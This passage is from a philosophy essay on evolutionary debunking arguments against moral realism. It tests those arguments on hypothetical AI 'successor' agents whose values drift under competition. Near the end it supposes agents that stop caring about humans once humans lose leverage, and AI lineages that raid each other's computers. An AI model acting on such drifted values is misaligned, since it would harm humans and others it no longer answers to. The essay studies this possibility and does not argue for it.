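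According to the notes, the dilemma also has a gap. Selection could have pushed people towards the moral truth even if grasping the truth was not what helped them survive and reproduce, because a third factor might explain both why a belief was useful and why it is true. Realists who give this kind of reply can accept all of Street's objections to the tracking account.

### Street's conclusion and Joyce's

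Street concludes that realism is false, not that our moral beliefs are mostly false, which she thinks would be far-fetched. If evaluative truths depend on our attitudes, it is no coincidence that they fit the attitudes selection helped to give us. On one version of her view, breaking a bone is bad because we judge it bad and would still do so after testing that judgement against our others.

*Applications in Metaethics* points out that the dilemma by itself shows only that either realism is false or we know very little about what matters, and a stubborn realist could accept that we know very little. The notes also question whether anti-realism rescues as much of this knowledge as Street thinks. If a person's reasons depend on that person's attitudes, my evolutionary history may explain why I am right about my own reasons, but not why I would be right about anybody else's. Humans can perhaps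 rely on having similar histories when judging each other's reasons, but not when judging what the successors have reason to do.

Richard Joyce reaches a different conclusion from a different starting point. Where Street is concerned with the content of our judgements, Joyce, in *The Myth of Morality*, is concerned with the capacity to make moral judgements at all. According to Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, recent work suggests that the human moral sense evolved chiefly to promote cooperation in small tribes. In Joyce's account, a mere desire to help others was too unreliable for this, because people get tired, distracted or tempted. Selection therefore gave them a disposition to believe that they are required to help. *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* sets out the argument that follows roughly like this:

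1. Humans evolved to make moral judgements because these improved our ancestors' fitness.
2. The judgements would have improved their fitness even if they were not true.
3. So humans would have evolved to make moral judgements even if they were not true.
4. So humans evolved to make them irrespective of their truth.
5. So our moral judgements are unjustified.

The second step is essential. Arithmetic presumably helped our ancestors too, but because they got the answers right. A mother who miscounted her children, for example, might leave one behind. Joyce's argument requires that moral judgements helped for some reason other than being true.

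To support the last step, Joyce imagines John, who is paranoid about Sally and would believe she was out to get him whatever she did. Sally may be out to get him, but John's belief is no reason to think so. Not everyone agrees that moral beliefs are like John's. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, Mogensen (2014) argues that debunking arguments fail if they rely on the claim that evolution did not select for true moral beliefs, although he thinks a different evolutionary argument can succeed.

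Joyce then argues that moral judgements are probably false. For this he needs independent evidence that there are no moral demands, just as John's psychiatrist would need independent evidence that Sally means no harm. An objection in the lecture notes is that Joyce's evidence is a version of Gilbert Harman's older argument that we do not need moral facts to explain anything we observe. If Harman's argument works, it does not depend on any claims about evolution.

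If Joyce is right that moral beliefs are unjustified, neither the successors nor their ancestors know whether animals matter. On Street's view, each group may know what it has reason to do, given its own attitudes, but there is no further fact about which group is right.

### How much moral content did selection fix?

Both arguments rely on a history that nobody observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes explaining a capacity from explaining how people use it. Evolution gave humans the abilities that physicists use, but it did not determine what physicists believe. People could similarly have evolved a moral capacity and then worked out much of morality for themselves. Alternatively, the capacity might be a by-product of intelligence, while evolved emotions influence people's moral conclusions.

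*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions Street's claim about content. Attitudes to slavery, women and gay people have changed within centuries or even decades, which is too fast for genetic evolution. The paper also suggests that Street chose convenient examples. Many people believe that racism is deplorable and that we should protect future generations, though neither belief has an obvious reproductive advantage. Hardly anyone thinks it is acceptable to kill one's stepchildren, though doing so might increase one's reproductive success.

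Norms also vary between societies. Almost all societies forbid some incest and some kinds of harm, but they disagree about which relatives and victims the rules cover. When experimenters asked people in many societies to divide a good with another player, the offers differed substantially. Finally, models of kin selection and reciprocity explain helpful behaviour but not why anyone believes that help is required.

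Street could accept much of this, since she says that selection influenced our judgements only indirectly. The variation also covers only a small part of the possible range, and no society on record treats the death of its children as a goal. But this defence concedes a lot, because selection may then explain why people care about survival, family and fairness at all, while culture and reflection settle most of the questions they argue about, including how much to spend on animals.

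The evidence for the innate moral sense that Joyce proposes is mixed as well. The psychologist Elliot Turiel found that American children at about age three distinguish moral rules from conventions. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* cites later studies in which the distinction appeared at much older ages, sometimes only in the late teens. Its boundaries also differed between cultures. Brazilians condemned some unusual sexual conduct as immoral that Americans considered merely unconventional.

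Isserow (2019), in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, adds that emotions such as guilt could have kept people cooperating without any moral concepts. Joyce also holds that morality requires language, but a group with language must already cooperate quite well, so it is less clear why it would need a moral sense to do so. Isserow thinks there is too little evidence to choose between the rival histories, and recommends suspending judgement. Pölzler (2017), in *Are moral judgements adaptations?*, also stresses how difficult it is to tell.

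Another possibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, is that people evolved to be tribal when outsiders seem threatening and more inclusive when they don't. If so, selection gave people a flexible response to their circumstances rather than a fixed set of values.

If culture has shaped our values more than genes have, the debunker needs a further argument. Street says that any cause of our values could raise the same dilemma if it meets two conditions. Its influence must be large enough that most of our judgements would be suspect if it were distorting them, and something other than tracking the truth must better explain its effects. Culture might fail the second condition, because people who learn from one another can take account of evidence and consistency.

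### Selection in the future

These doubts about human history matter less for the successor population. The successors copy their values more or less directly, so selection can act on the content of those values, whereas humans don't inherit their opinions about animals through their genes. We also know why some variants spread, because the reason is part of the example.

Both of Street's conditions seem to hold. A thousand rounds of copying have changed the agents' values thoroughly, and we can explain the change well without appealing to moral truth. Agents who keep promises to their equals find trading partners. Giving to animals reduces the number of copies an agent leaves, and would have done so by the same amount whether or not animals matter.

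Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the consequence precise. Let M be the claim that animals matter independently of anyone's attitudes, and let I be the fact that the successors end up indifferent to them. Then

P(M | I) / P(not M | I) = [P(I | M) / P(I | not M)] × [P(M) / P(not M)]

If the successors were equally likely to become indifferent whether or not animals matter, the fraction in the first square brackets is 1, and the odds that animals matter don't change. Neither the successors' indifference nor their agreement about promises is evidence of a moral truth. A realist could reply that moral facts affect who gains resources, or that the successors changed their minds for good reasons. But if selection alone explains the change, the realist has no reason to expect further selection to improve the successors' values.

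Calling the change a loss assumes that the ancestors' values were a good standard, but those values also came partly from selection. A realist who starts out 90 percent confident that animals matter has to explain where that confidence came from. If it came from feelings that people would have had whatever the moral truth, the realist is in the same position as the person who dreamt about the train.

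Suppose that morality consists of 20 yes-or-no questions, and that competition eventually replaces every answer with one that has an even chance of being right. Agents should then expect to end up with about 10 right answers, which is a loss if they began with 14 and an improvement if they began with 6. The debunking argument removes the realist's grounds for saying which of these cases applies to humans.

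The ancestors might still have an advantage over their successors. Natural selection explains favouritism towards one's own group more easily than concern for animals. If people came to care about animals by recognising good reasons, the successors have lost something the ancestors knew. But people might instead care because a sympathy that evolved for human infants extends to other creatures with large eyes and high voices. A realist would need evidence that people were recognising good reasons, and the difficulty of explaining the concern by selection doesn't provide it.

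So a realist who accepts the debunking argument doesn't know whether the successors' values are better or worse than ours, which is different from knowing that the change is harmless. Someone who realises they only dreamt their train's departure time hasn't learned that it doesn't matter when they get to the station. If animal suffering matters, the successors may be ignoring an enormous amount of it, and the debunking argument doesn't show that it is unimportant. "The change is harmless" is also an evaluative claim, so a realist who has lost confidence in evaluative judgements generally has no basis for making it.

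Ignorance of the moral truth may even give the realist a reason for caution, such as preserving a minority of agents who still care about animals, in case those agents are right. This advice also depends on an evaluative judgement, that neglecting animals would be bad if they matter. But that judgement is nearly true by definition, so a realist can probably keep it.

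## Can selected beliefs match moral facts that cause nothing?

The debunking argument is hardest for non-naturalist realists to answer, because moral facts that cause nothing cannot affect how many descendants anyone leaves. If people nevertheless have many true moral beliefs, non-naturalists need to explain why.

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, thinks this is the most serious version of the challenge. When two things match, one has often produced the other. Non-naturalists can't say that moral truths produce our beliefs, since those truths cause nothing, or that our beliefs produce the truths, since that would be anti-realism. But two clocks can show the same time without affecting each other if the same person set both. Enoch offers a third-factor explanation of this kind, which he calls a pre-established harmony, with survival as the third factor.

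### Survival, pleasure and rights

Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, quotes the core of Enoch's argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. So it is usually somewhat good to act in ways that promote survival.
3. Selection favours creatures that act in those ways.
4. An efficient way to get creatures to do so is to make them believe that it is good.
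5. So the moral beliefs that selection produces tend to be true.

Selected beliefs could match moral facts without anyone detecting that survival is good. The belief that people should feed their children spreads because it keeps children alive, and it is true because their survival is good. Selection favours leaving descendants rather than survival itself, and a salmon that dies after spawning may have left many. But human parents usually had to stay alive for years to raise a child, so survival and reproduction mostly went together.

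In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune starts instead from the claim that pleasure is usually good for whoever feels it and pain usually bad. Our ancestors came to enjoy nourishing food, sex, status and their children's welfare because people who enjoyed these things pursued them harder and left more descendants. People also tend to think what they enjoy is good, and if pleasure is good, they tend to be right. If our ancestors had evolved to enjoy bitter leaves, eating bitter leaves would have been good for them, and they would have believed it was.

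Skarsaune accepts that selection may have misled people about other things, for example by giving them a tendency to repay harm with harm or to treat outsiders worse. But he thinks these tendencies are weaker than the belief that starving is bad, which is much harder to give up. His evidence is that Christian ethics rejects repaying harm with harm, and most people he knows reject treating outsiders worse.

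Street anticipated this sort of reply and objected that pain already involves an attitude, because a sensation that nobody minded would not be pain. Skarsaune answers that realists never claimed that value is independent of what people feel, only of what they believe or judge. Someone in agony who sincerely judged that it wasn't bad would be mistaken. This seems a fair answer, since a person's feelings can make them badly off whatever their opinions about those feelings.

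In the philosopher Erik Wielenberg's version, certain cognitive capacities give a being rights. Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* explains that anyone who can believe in rights must have those capacities, and so must have rights. Selection gave humans the capacities, which explain both the belief and its truth. "I have rights" would then be like "I can understand a sentence", which nobody could believe falsely.

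### Are realists entitled to their starting points?

All three replies begin with a moral claim. This seems circular, because the debunker has asked why we should trust any of our moral beliefs. Moral Apologetics makes this objection to Wielenberg, arguing that a sceptic can say evolution gave us the belief in rights whether or not rights exist.

In *Tracking the Moral Truth*, Hull argues that natural causes cannot supply the missing moral claim. He discusses Kevin Brosnan's version of the reply, in which people believe that cooperation is good because having that belief improved their ancestors' fitness. Cooperation does promote wellbeing, but that makes it good only if promoting wellbeing is good, and no fact about fitness makes promoting wellbeing good. Enoch and Skarsaune could agree, because they don't claim that evolution made survival or pleasure good, but they still need a reason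 to believe that these things are good.

The successor population could make an argument just like Enoch's. Suppose its members think that gathering resources is good in itself. Selection favours agents who gather resources, so it favours agents who believe that gathering them is good. The successors could conclude that their moral beliefs tend to be true. If we reply that their starting point is false and Enoch's is true, a debunker will ask how we know.

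Skarsaune tries to avoid the problem by considering both possibilities. If pleasure is good, selection led us towards the truth. If it isn't, many of our beliefs are false whatever theory we hold, including the belief that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin. So realism can't be faulted for implying that we would be badly wrong in that case. But the argument doesn't establish whether pleasure is good, which is what the debunker wanted to know.

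Realists often answer that perception has the same problem. People think selection gave us fairly accurate eyesight because animals that misjudge cliffs die young. But we know about animals and cliffs only because we trust our eyes. As Shafer-Landau says, if we had to set aside every perceptual belief, we could not show that perception is reliable. Yet hardly anyone concludes that perception is unreliable. Shafer-Landau thinks we should likewise be allowed to use some moral beliefs to check others.

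The comparison has some force, but we can use perception to find errors in perception. Someone with a ruler, for example, can find that two lines that look unequal are the same length. Moral beliefs can correct one another too. Someone who thinks strangers matter can conclude that selection has biased people against them. But the starting points of the third-factor replies are never tested this way. Selection would have led us to think survival is good whether or not it is.

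Shafer-Landau accepts part of the charge. He imagines spinning someone round until they are dizzy and then asking them to point west. If they doubt their sense of direction, the feeling that west is to their left should not reassure them, and they need a landmark. Similarly, he thinks, people who are unsure whether evolution has ruined their moral judgement can't use that judgement to restore their confidence in it, though people who have already found good reasons to reject the debunking argument can rely on it. So a third-factor reply can help a confident realist explain why their beliefs match the truth, but it shouldn't persuade someone in real doubt.

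### What debunkers have to prove

Shafer-Landau therefore relies more on showing that the debunkers haven't made their case. He thinks they need strong evidence that selection shaped nearly all our moral beliefs, because even they admit that many of these beliefs initially seem very plausible. Compassion for vulnerable strangers and kindness to small animals do not seem to help people leave more descendants. Debunkers can say that these beliefs grew out of a sympathy that was once useful, but they would have to show this for each such belief, and Shafer-Landau thinks they are very far from having done so. If they insist that every moral belief has an evolutionary origin, it is hard to see what could count as evidence against them.

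He also thinks that evolution only inclines people towards certain beliefs, whereas Joyce compares it to a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Anyone who suspects they have taken the pill should stop trusting the belief. But people can resist an inclination, as abolitionists in the American South resisted the views of the society around them. This example assumes that the abolitionists were right, which a thorough sceptic won't grant. It is also less reassuring about the successors, because they copy values directly, which is closer to taking the pill.

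Shafer-Landau also objects to Street's own view. She thinks moral truths follow from our attitudes by some correct procedure, so people could discover them by applying it. But evolution may have influenced her choice of procedure as well. He argues that if she can trust her reasoning about which procedure is correct, realists can trust similar reasoning of their own. He admits that this does not answer error theorists, who claim no moral knowledge.

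### The comparison with mathematics

People seem to know some things about facts that cause nothing. One of Shafer-Landau's examples is that nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time. Arithmetic is another. Joyce assumes that any argument that undermines "1 + 1 = 2" must be mistaken, and he intends his own argument to spare arithmetic because getting sums right was useful. If two people are hiding behind some bushes, with one lion to the left and another to the right, the person who thinks that one and one make zero is more likely to walk out and get eaten than the person who thinks they make two.

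Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, replies that we can explain who survives without referring to numbers. It is enough that there is a lion on the left, a different lion on the right, and no others. But realists about mathematics understand "1 + 1 = 2" as a claim about numbers themselves, and believing it would have kept people away from the lions even if numbers did not exist. Clarke-Doane concludes that if debunking arguments undermine our moral beliefs, they undermine our mathematical beliefs too.

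This is good news for moral realists only if mathematical realism is secure, and mathematical realism may be easier to defend than moral realism. In *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024), Clarke-Doane argues that many mathematical questions do not need a single answer. For example, parallel lines behave differently in different geometries, and none of these geometries is the correct one as pure mathematics. If mathematical reality is rich enough to include them all, mathematicians could hardly fail to describe some part of it. Moral questions are different, he says, because we have to decide what to do. The successors either spend money on animals or they don't, and the existence of many moral systems would not settle which they should do.

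### Could our moral beliefs easily have been false?

Clarke-Doane also asks what debunkers mean when they say that true moral beliefs would be a coincidence. He considers two meanings, which *Modal Security* (2020), a paper he wrote with Dan Baras, defines as follows:

- A belief is **sensitive** if we would not have held it had it been false, using the same method to decide.
- A belief is **safe** if we could not easily have had a false belief about the matter, using the same method.

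Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock has a true belief, but not a safe one, because they would have been wrong if they had looked ten minutes later.

Sensitivity doesn't help the debunker much. Most philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been false, so there is no possible situation in which they are false and we still believe them. We could try to imagine an impossible situation, but then ordinary beliefs fail the test too. If atoms arranged like a chair had somehow failed to make up a chair, we would still have believed that they did.

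Debunkers seem to have a better chance of showing that our moral beliefs are not safe, meaning that they could easily have been false. If the basic moral truths could not have been different, debunkers must show that we could easily have held different beliefs about them. Yet they often suggest that selection pushed us strongly towards the beliefs we have. If so, these beliefs are safe, provided they are true. Clarke-Doane's principle of Modal Security would then protect them from the debunking argument. Under this principle, information undermines all our beliefs of some kind only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both sensitive and safe. He admits in *Debunking Arguments* that it is uncertain whether the principle is right.

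Arguably, we can have reason to give up a belief even if it is sensitive and safe. Suppose a machine makes everyone in a town believe that an enormous number is prime, and could not easily have given them any other belief, but its makers never checked whether the number is prime. If it is prime, it is necessarily prime, so the belief is sensitive and safe. But the townspeople should surely stop trusting the belief when they learn about the machine. Many philosophers would say that the townspeople need some explanation of why their belief fits the truth. Third-factor replies try to provide such an explanation for moral beliefs.

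Darwin suggested that humans could have held different moral beliefs. The Evangelical Philosophical Society's *The Contingency Problem* quotes his example that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Pellegrino (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Normative Realism*, discusses possible worlds in which evolution went differently, and argues that most of our moral beliefs are true in the worlds most like ours. He regards worries about more distant possibilities as ordinary scepticism, which could be raised about almost any belief.

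This is plausible for the belief that pain is bad, which people hold almost everywhere. It is less plausible for beliefs about slavery, which human societies have changed within a few centuries. The successors' beliefs are even less secure. If customers had preferred to deal with firms that gave money to animals, a thousand rounds of copying might have produced agents who cared a great deal about animals. So even if the successors happened to be right about morality, they could easily have been wrong.

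### Would the match survive a change of agent?

The three third-factor replies defend human beliefs. Searle (2015), in *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?*, turned to Wielenberg's book while thinking about other types of intelligence. The discussion below of what the replies imply about the successor population extends the reasoning of Enoch, Skarsaune and Wielenberg rather than reporting their claims.

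If the successors feel nothing, their survival may not be good. People usually want a company to survive for the sake of its workers and customers, and a successor without feelings might likewise matter only for the sake of others. Even if the successors do feel, selection favours making copies, and software can do that without surviving. For example, an agent that deletes itself to free computing power for two copies does very well under selection. Enoch's argument would then need the premise that copying is good, which is much less obvious than that survival is good.

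Skarsaune's argument applies only to agents who feel pleasure and who value things because they enjoy them. If the successors feel nothing, pleasure can neither guide their values nor make what they value good for them. If they have feelings but copy their values directly, they could value things they don't enjoy. If they come to value closing deals because they enjoy it, closing deals will be good for them, and their new values will be correct to that extent. But this gives them no reason to consider animals, because Skarsaune's premise is about what is good or bad for the one who feels it. Agents could be right about their own pleasures and still miss the importance of everyone else's pain, as humans often have.

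Wielenberg's argument holds up best. If purely intellectual capacities are enough for rights, successors who believe they have rights are correct, even if they feel nothing. If rights require feeling, they may be wrong. Either way, the argument does not address beings that cannot think about rights. The successors might conclude that animals have no rights, but this would be a mistake, because a capacity can be sufficient for rights without being necessary.

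So beliefs that matched the moral truth in human ancestors might not match it in a different kind of agent, and this affects what a realist should think about value drift. In the earlier example of 20 moral questions, the debunking argument left us unable to say whether humans would begin with more or fewer than 10 right answers. A realist who accepts a third-factor reply for humans, but doubts that it holds for their successors, should expect humans to begin with more than 10. If competition then replaces those answers with ones no better than guesses, the realist should expect the number of right answers to fall.

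## Could selection track natural moral facts?

Naturalist realists have an answer to the debunking argument that non-naturalists lack. If moral facts are natural facts with effects, creatures that notice them may do better than those that don't, just as animals do better if they notice predators. Selection could then favour moral beliefs because they are true, and competition might even make the successors' beliefs more accurate. Copp (2012), in *Varieties of Moral Naturalism*, calls naturalism an optimistic position, but whether the optimism is justified depends on which natural facts are the moral ones.

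### Is the more evolved better?

In the nineteenth century, Herbert Spencer proposed that better conduct is more evolved conduct. By "more evolved" he meant conduct that does more to prolong and enrich life for the agent, its offspring and its fellows, and he expected evolution to make people more cooperative. If he was right, selection would almost certainly track moral truth. On a crude reading, successors would be better than their ancestors merely because they had survived a longer competition.

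The biologist T. H. Huxley, who had defended Darwin in public for decades, attacked this way of thinking in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. "Fittest" only means best suited to the conditions, though it sounds like "best". If the climate cooled enough, Huxley said, the fittest survivors might be lichens and microscopic organisms. He thought moral progress required people to resist the struggle for existence rather than imitate it.

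G. E. Moore objected in 1903 that "good" does not mean "more evolved" or stand for any other natural property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* sets out his open question argument. If someone defines "good" as having some natural property, such as being more evolved, a person who knows that a thing has that property can still sensibly ask whether it is good. By contrast, nobody who understands the word "bachelor" can wonder whether bachelors are unmarried.

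This proves less than Moore thought. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, and chemists discovered that it was. Modern naturalists say that we could similarly discover what goodness is, even if the meaning of the word doesn't tell us. This reply defends naturalism in general, but Spencer would still need evidence for his own proposal, and Huxley's example of the lichens is evidence against it.

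Bloomfield (2023) writes in *Function, Fitness, Flourishing* that most naturalist realists since Moore have avoided linking morality directly to evolution, but he bases morality on biological function. He thinks parents who neglect their children fail to do what they ought in the same sense as a heart that is having a heart attack. He defines flourishing separately for each species, using ideas derived from fitness. But on one common theory of function, which his view allows, a trait's function is whatever effect led selection to favour it. By that standard, successors who save money by ignoring animals seem to be functioning perfectly.

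### Human needs and social discontent

Richard Boyd, in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), starts from human needs, which include food and medical care, but probably also friendship, cooperation, art, exercise and some control over one's own life. In moderation, these goods support one another. Someone with friends is more likely to stay healthy, for example, and good health makes it easier to see friends. Mutual respect, democracy and education help to sustain this cluster of goods. Boyd defines moral goodness by the cluster and the mechanisms that sustain it. He compares moral choice to designing a car, where engineers balance economy, performance and comfort, and look for inventions that provide more of all three.

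If Boyd is right, people can learn about goodness by observation. He treats political changes as natural experiments, and says that people could not have understood what democracy contributes to human life until the first limited democracies appeared. He also thinks evolution helps explain why people recognise many of their own needs and those of others. A parent who couldn't tell when a child was hungry would probably leave fewer descendants.

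Boyd accepts that powerful people distort moral beliefs. The doctrine that kings rule by divine right, for instance, served kings and aristocrats. But he argues that the doctrine would have been useless to them if people had not generally used moral language to talk about real needs.

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes how a society could correct such distortions. He identifies what is right with what people would rationally approve if they had full and vivid information and gave equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. If a society disregards a group's interests, the group may become discontented and lose morale, ignore the authorities or rebel, which puts pressure on the society to take those interests into account. The discontent can start while everyone still believes the society is just. In that case, the disregard for the group's interests explains the discontent,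 rather than anyone's belief about it, so a moral fact has had an effect.

Railton does not think this feedback guarantees progress. The group may be too scattered, weak or frightened to act, or may not know what it is missing. Plantation slavery in the New World, for example, lasted hundreds of years. At most, he expects an uneven long-run trend towards including groups that can mobilise, and he thinks some circumstances would produce the opposite.

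He expects the feedback to work best for rules against aggression, theft and promise-breaking, because nearly everyone could harm others in these ways and nearly everyone gains from the rules. It should work worst where one side has far more power, as under slavery, and on what people owe to unrelated others. The successors' values seem to fit this pattern closely.

### Standards that make cooperation work

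Copp, in *Morality in a Natural World*, defends a society-centred theory. Roughly, a moral standard is justified if it belongs to the code that would best enable a society to meet its needs. Societies need to maintain their populations, get their members to cooperate and keep peace with neighbouring societies. On this theory, the belief that torture is wrong is true if the code that best serves these needs forbids torture. Groups that met these needs presumably did better than groups that didn't. Copp therefore thinks selection led people to "quasi-track" the moral truth, meaning that it brought their moral beliefs close enough to the truth for reflection to correct the remaining errors.

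*Evolution and Moral Realism* (Sterelny and Fraser 2016) makes a related proposal, that moral truths are the rules in the best available sets of norms for a group. Those norms produce large gains from cooperation and distribute them fairly enough that almost everyone has an incentive to keep cooperating. People could learn such rules partly through their emotions, as when someone shares food and feels pleased at the other person's pleasure. They can also watch whether neighbours with different norms help one another or feud. Groups with better norms may also outcompete groups with worse ones.

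For example, Sterelny and Fraser think that the rule against cruelty spread partly because it is true, meaning that it supports cooperation. They conjecture that if cooperation had depended on wide support for cruel punishment, people would feel differently about cruelty. This is what we would expect if moral beliefs track facts about cooperation. They also largely accept the uncomfortable consequence that, in such a world, the best norms might let people enjoy the suffering of bullies and freeloaders.

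Sterelny and Fraser claim only a partial vindication of moral thinking, which they compare to ancient astronomy. Ancient astronomers were badly wrong about what the stars were, but they knew enough about how the stars moved to help sailors navigate. Beliefs about witches had no such practical success, since burning witches never prevented a crop failure. Moral beliefs are a mixture of these two kinds because they serve several purposes. Some mark membership of a group or make behaviour predictable. If a society forbids men and women to talk to each other, a person who breaks the rule will suffer for it, even though the rule damages cooperation. Elites also promote norms that suit them. Sterelny and Fraser suggest that moral beliefs may have tracked cooperation better among prehistoric foragers, who were fairly equal, than in the first states.

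### Truth and usefulness together

Street argued that we can explain common moral judgements by the useful behaviour they produced, without supposing that the judgements were true. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, replies that an explanation can include both the behaviour and the truth of the judgements. Cockroaches have tiny hairs that sense moving air, which often means that a predator is approaching. The hairs trigger a nerve signal, and the cockroach runs the other way. The signal is useful only because it both corresponds to predators and makes the cockroach run. Likewise, the judgement that people should care for their children may have spread both because it was true and because it led them to do so.

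Artiga also answers Street's complaint that the tracking account needs extra entities. If moral facts are social facts that everyone already believes in, the account adds no new entities, and it isn't mysterious how such facts could affect survival. He claims only that Street hasn't ruled out the possibility that moral beliefs track moral facts.

The cockroach's habit of running from moving air would stop being useful if moving air had nothing to do with predators. We can test a moral belief the same way, by asking whether it would have stopped being useful if the moral facts had been different. Suppose moral facts are facts about cooperation. The successors' belief in keeping promises to their equals then passes the test, because it would bring them no advantage if broken promises did no damage to cooperation. But if the relevant fact is how much animals suffer, the successors' indifference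 fails, because it is equally useful to them however much animals suffer.

### Which natural facts are the moral ones?

Street accepts that selection could have made people good at detecting many natural facts, but she objects that naturalists still need to say which of these facts are moral. If the answer depends on our attitudes, the view is not realist in her sense. She concluded this about Railton's account of a person's own good. His account of what is right seems to have the same problem because it builds on his account of a person's good.

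If our attitudes don't determine which natural facts are the moral ones, naturalists have to discover which ones are. Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink, two leading naturalists, say we can discover this by ordinary moral reasoning, starting from judgements that seem as certain as any, such as that Hitler was depraved. But Street argues that selection has influenced the judgements we start from. If that influence has nothing to do with which natural facts are the moral ones, we have probably picked the wrong facts. It is hard to believe that selection helped us pick the right ones. Noticing that a broken promise would anger a neighbour might have saved an ancestor's life, but it is much less clear what our ancestors would have gained from knowing that goodness consists in stable cooperation.

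Copp's theory faces a similar difficulty. Artiga notes that Copp shows a close fit between the beliefs that helped groups succeed and those his theory counts as true. But Street already agrees that useful beliefs and supposedly true ones coincide, and she asks for an explanation. A forum commenter, angra mainyu, quotes her 2008 reply to Copp, which concludes that his view is not realist in the sense her dilemma targets. Millum's *A Biological Alternative to Moral Explanations* (2008) raises a related problem for naturalists. Millum uses a biological account of what morality is for to identify a natural kind that could explain what naturalists want moral facts to explain, but he argues that this kind would not settle what is good.

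Naturalists could reply that Street asks for too much. People recognised water for thousands of years before anyone knew it was H2O, and biologists sorted organisms into species quite reliably before Darwin explained why the groups existed. People might likewise track goodness without knowing what it is. But people could point to samples of water, and the word referred to whatever those samples were made of. Boyd thinks "good" gets its reference in a similar way, from the property that regulates how people use the word. On his view, our beliefs about what is good tend to be true of the cluster of human goods because that cluster has influenced what we say.

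### Moral Twin Earth

In 1992 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons published an objection to this theory of reference. They adapted a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam about a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. The inhabitants call it "water". If they say that "water" is not H2O, they aren't contradicting us, because they are talking about a different substance.

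On Moral Twin Earth, people use the word "right" much as we do, to decide how to act and to praise or blame one another. But their psychology is different (perhaps they feel guilt more easily than we do and sympathy less), so a different natural property regulates their use of the word. Suppose our use depends on the consequences of actions, while theirs depends on a set of strict duties. On Boyd's theory, the two words refer to different properties, so a human who says a particular lie is right and a Twin Earther who says it isn't are not contradicting each other. Yet they seem to disagree, since one recommends telling the lie and the other opposes it.

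Selection could produce two populations of AI agents that use "right" differently. In one, any stranger might be a future trading partner, and agents call an action right if everyone who can walk away from a deal would accept it. In the other, lineages raid each other's computers, and agents call an action right if it strengthens their own lineage. Selection favours agents in each population who detect the relevant property accurately. When both populations come across a helpless lineage, the first says it would be wrong to seize its computers and the second says it would be right. If "right" refers to whatever property regulates its use, both may be correct. Each population has tracked a real property, but doing so has not brought them closer to agreeing about what to do.

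Boyd might deny that the second population's word means "right", because he thinks we identify moral words in other languages by their connection with human goods and harms. We may be able to translate the word this way, but that doesn't show that the raiders should care about what our word refers to. Janice Dowell has replied to Horgan and Timmons that our intuitions about what words mean in an imaginary language are poor evidence, because we are not competent speakers of it. If she is right, naturalists can accept that the two populations mean different things, but they would still have to explain why both should follow the first population's standard.

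### The successors and the powerless

Under Railton's account, whether selection corrects a wrong depends on what the victims can do about it. In a simplified case, a firm gains b by harming some group, and with probability p the group responds in a way that costs the firm c. Selection favours firms that stop the harm if

p × c > b

Suppose a firm gains 5 units by cheating a supplier but faces a 40 percent chance of a boycott that would cost it 20. The expected cost is 8, so honest firms do better. If the firm instead saves 5 units by keeping animals in tiny cages, the expected cost is zero because the animals can't organise a boycott. It would still be zero if the cages were ten times worse for the animals. The harm affects selection only if it makes somebody more likely to respond or makes the response more costly.

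Somebody else could respond on the animals' behalf. Railton says that children and future generations can't mobilise effectively, and suggests that other people put pressure on society for them because those people have come to share their interests. Some of the successors' ancestors could have done this for animals by refusing to trade with cruel firms. But an agent that turns down profitable trades leaves fewer copies, so selection would tend to remove the animals' allies too.

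It is unclear whether Railton's account implies that the successors are wrong about animals. He describes his moral point of view as impartial but human. If animals count among those affected, the successors' society is badly wrong, and the feedback won't correct it. If only human interests count, the successors' own interests don't count either, which seems arbitrary if they have interests.

Copp's theory is more favorable to the successors. Their society needs to keep its computers running, maintain cooperation and avoid wars, and a rule about keeping promises to equals helps with all of this. Concern for animals probably doesn't, unless agents who mistreat animals also become worse partners. So the successors could be right, by the standards that suit their society, to spend nothing on animals. Their ancestors could also have been right to spend something, if a shared concern for animals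 helped to hold their society together. The change in values would then be neither a loss nor a gain in moral accuracy, because the moral truth would have changed too. Many people would take this as a reason to reject Copp's theory rather than to approve of the successors.

Even on Copp's theory, selection might lead the successors away from the truth, because it acts on individual agents, and what benefits an agent can harm its society. For example, firms that secretly overload a shared power grid might make more copies of themselves until the grid fails. Competition between societies could eliminate such habits, and agents could learn from societies that avoided them. But if the successors belong to a single worldwide economy, they would have no other societies to compete with or learn from.

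Humans could eventually become powerless too. As long as firms need human workers, customers or permission, people can punish firms that mistreat them. If firms needed none of these, the successors could have accurate beliefs about stable cooperation and still care no more about humans than they do about animals.

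## Could moral insight come as a by-product of intelligence?

If selection favours only the moral beliefs that help agents compete, the successors will probably stay indifferent to animals. But abilities that evolve for one purpose often have other uses. People evolved a general ability to reason because it helped them with problems such as finding food and outwitting rivals. Much later, some of them used it to understand black holes, although that understanding had played no part in the ability's evolution.

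Some realists think people acquired moral knowledge in the same way. Selection favours general reasoning because it is useful, but people can apply it to any subject, so they may discover moral truths that never helped anyone reproduce. Non-naturalists can use this by-product argument too, since it doesn't require moral facts to affect who survives. It also offers some hope for the successors, because agents clever enough to negotiate complicated contracts might be clever enough to see that animals matter.

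### Singer's escalator

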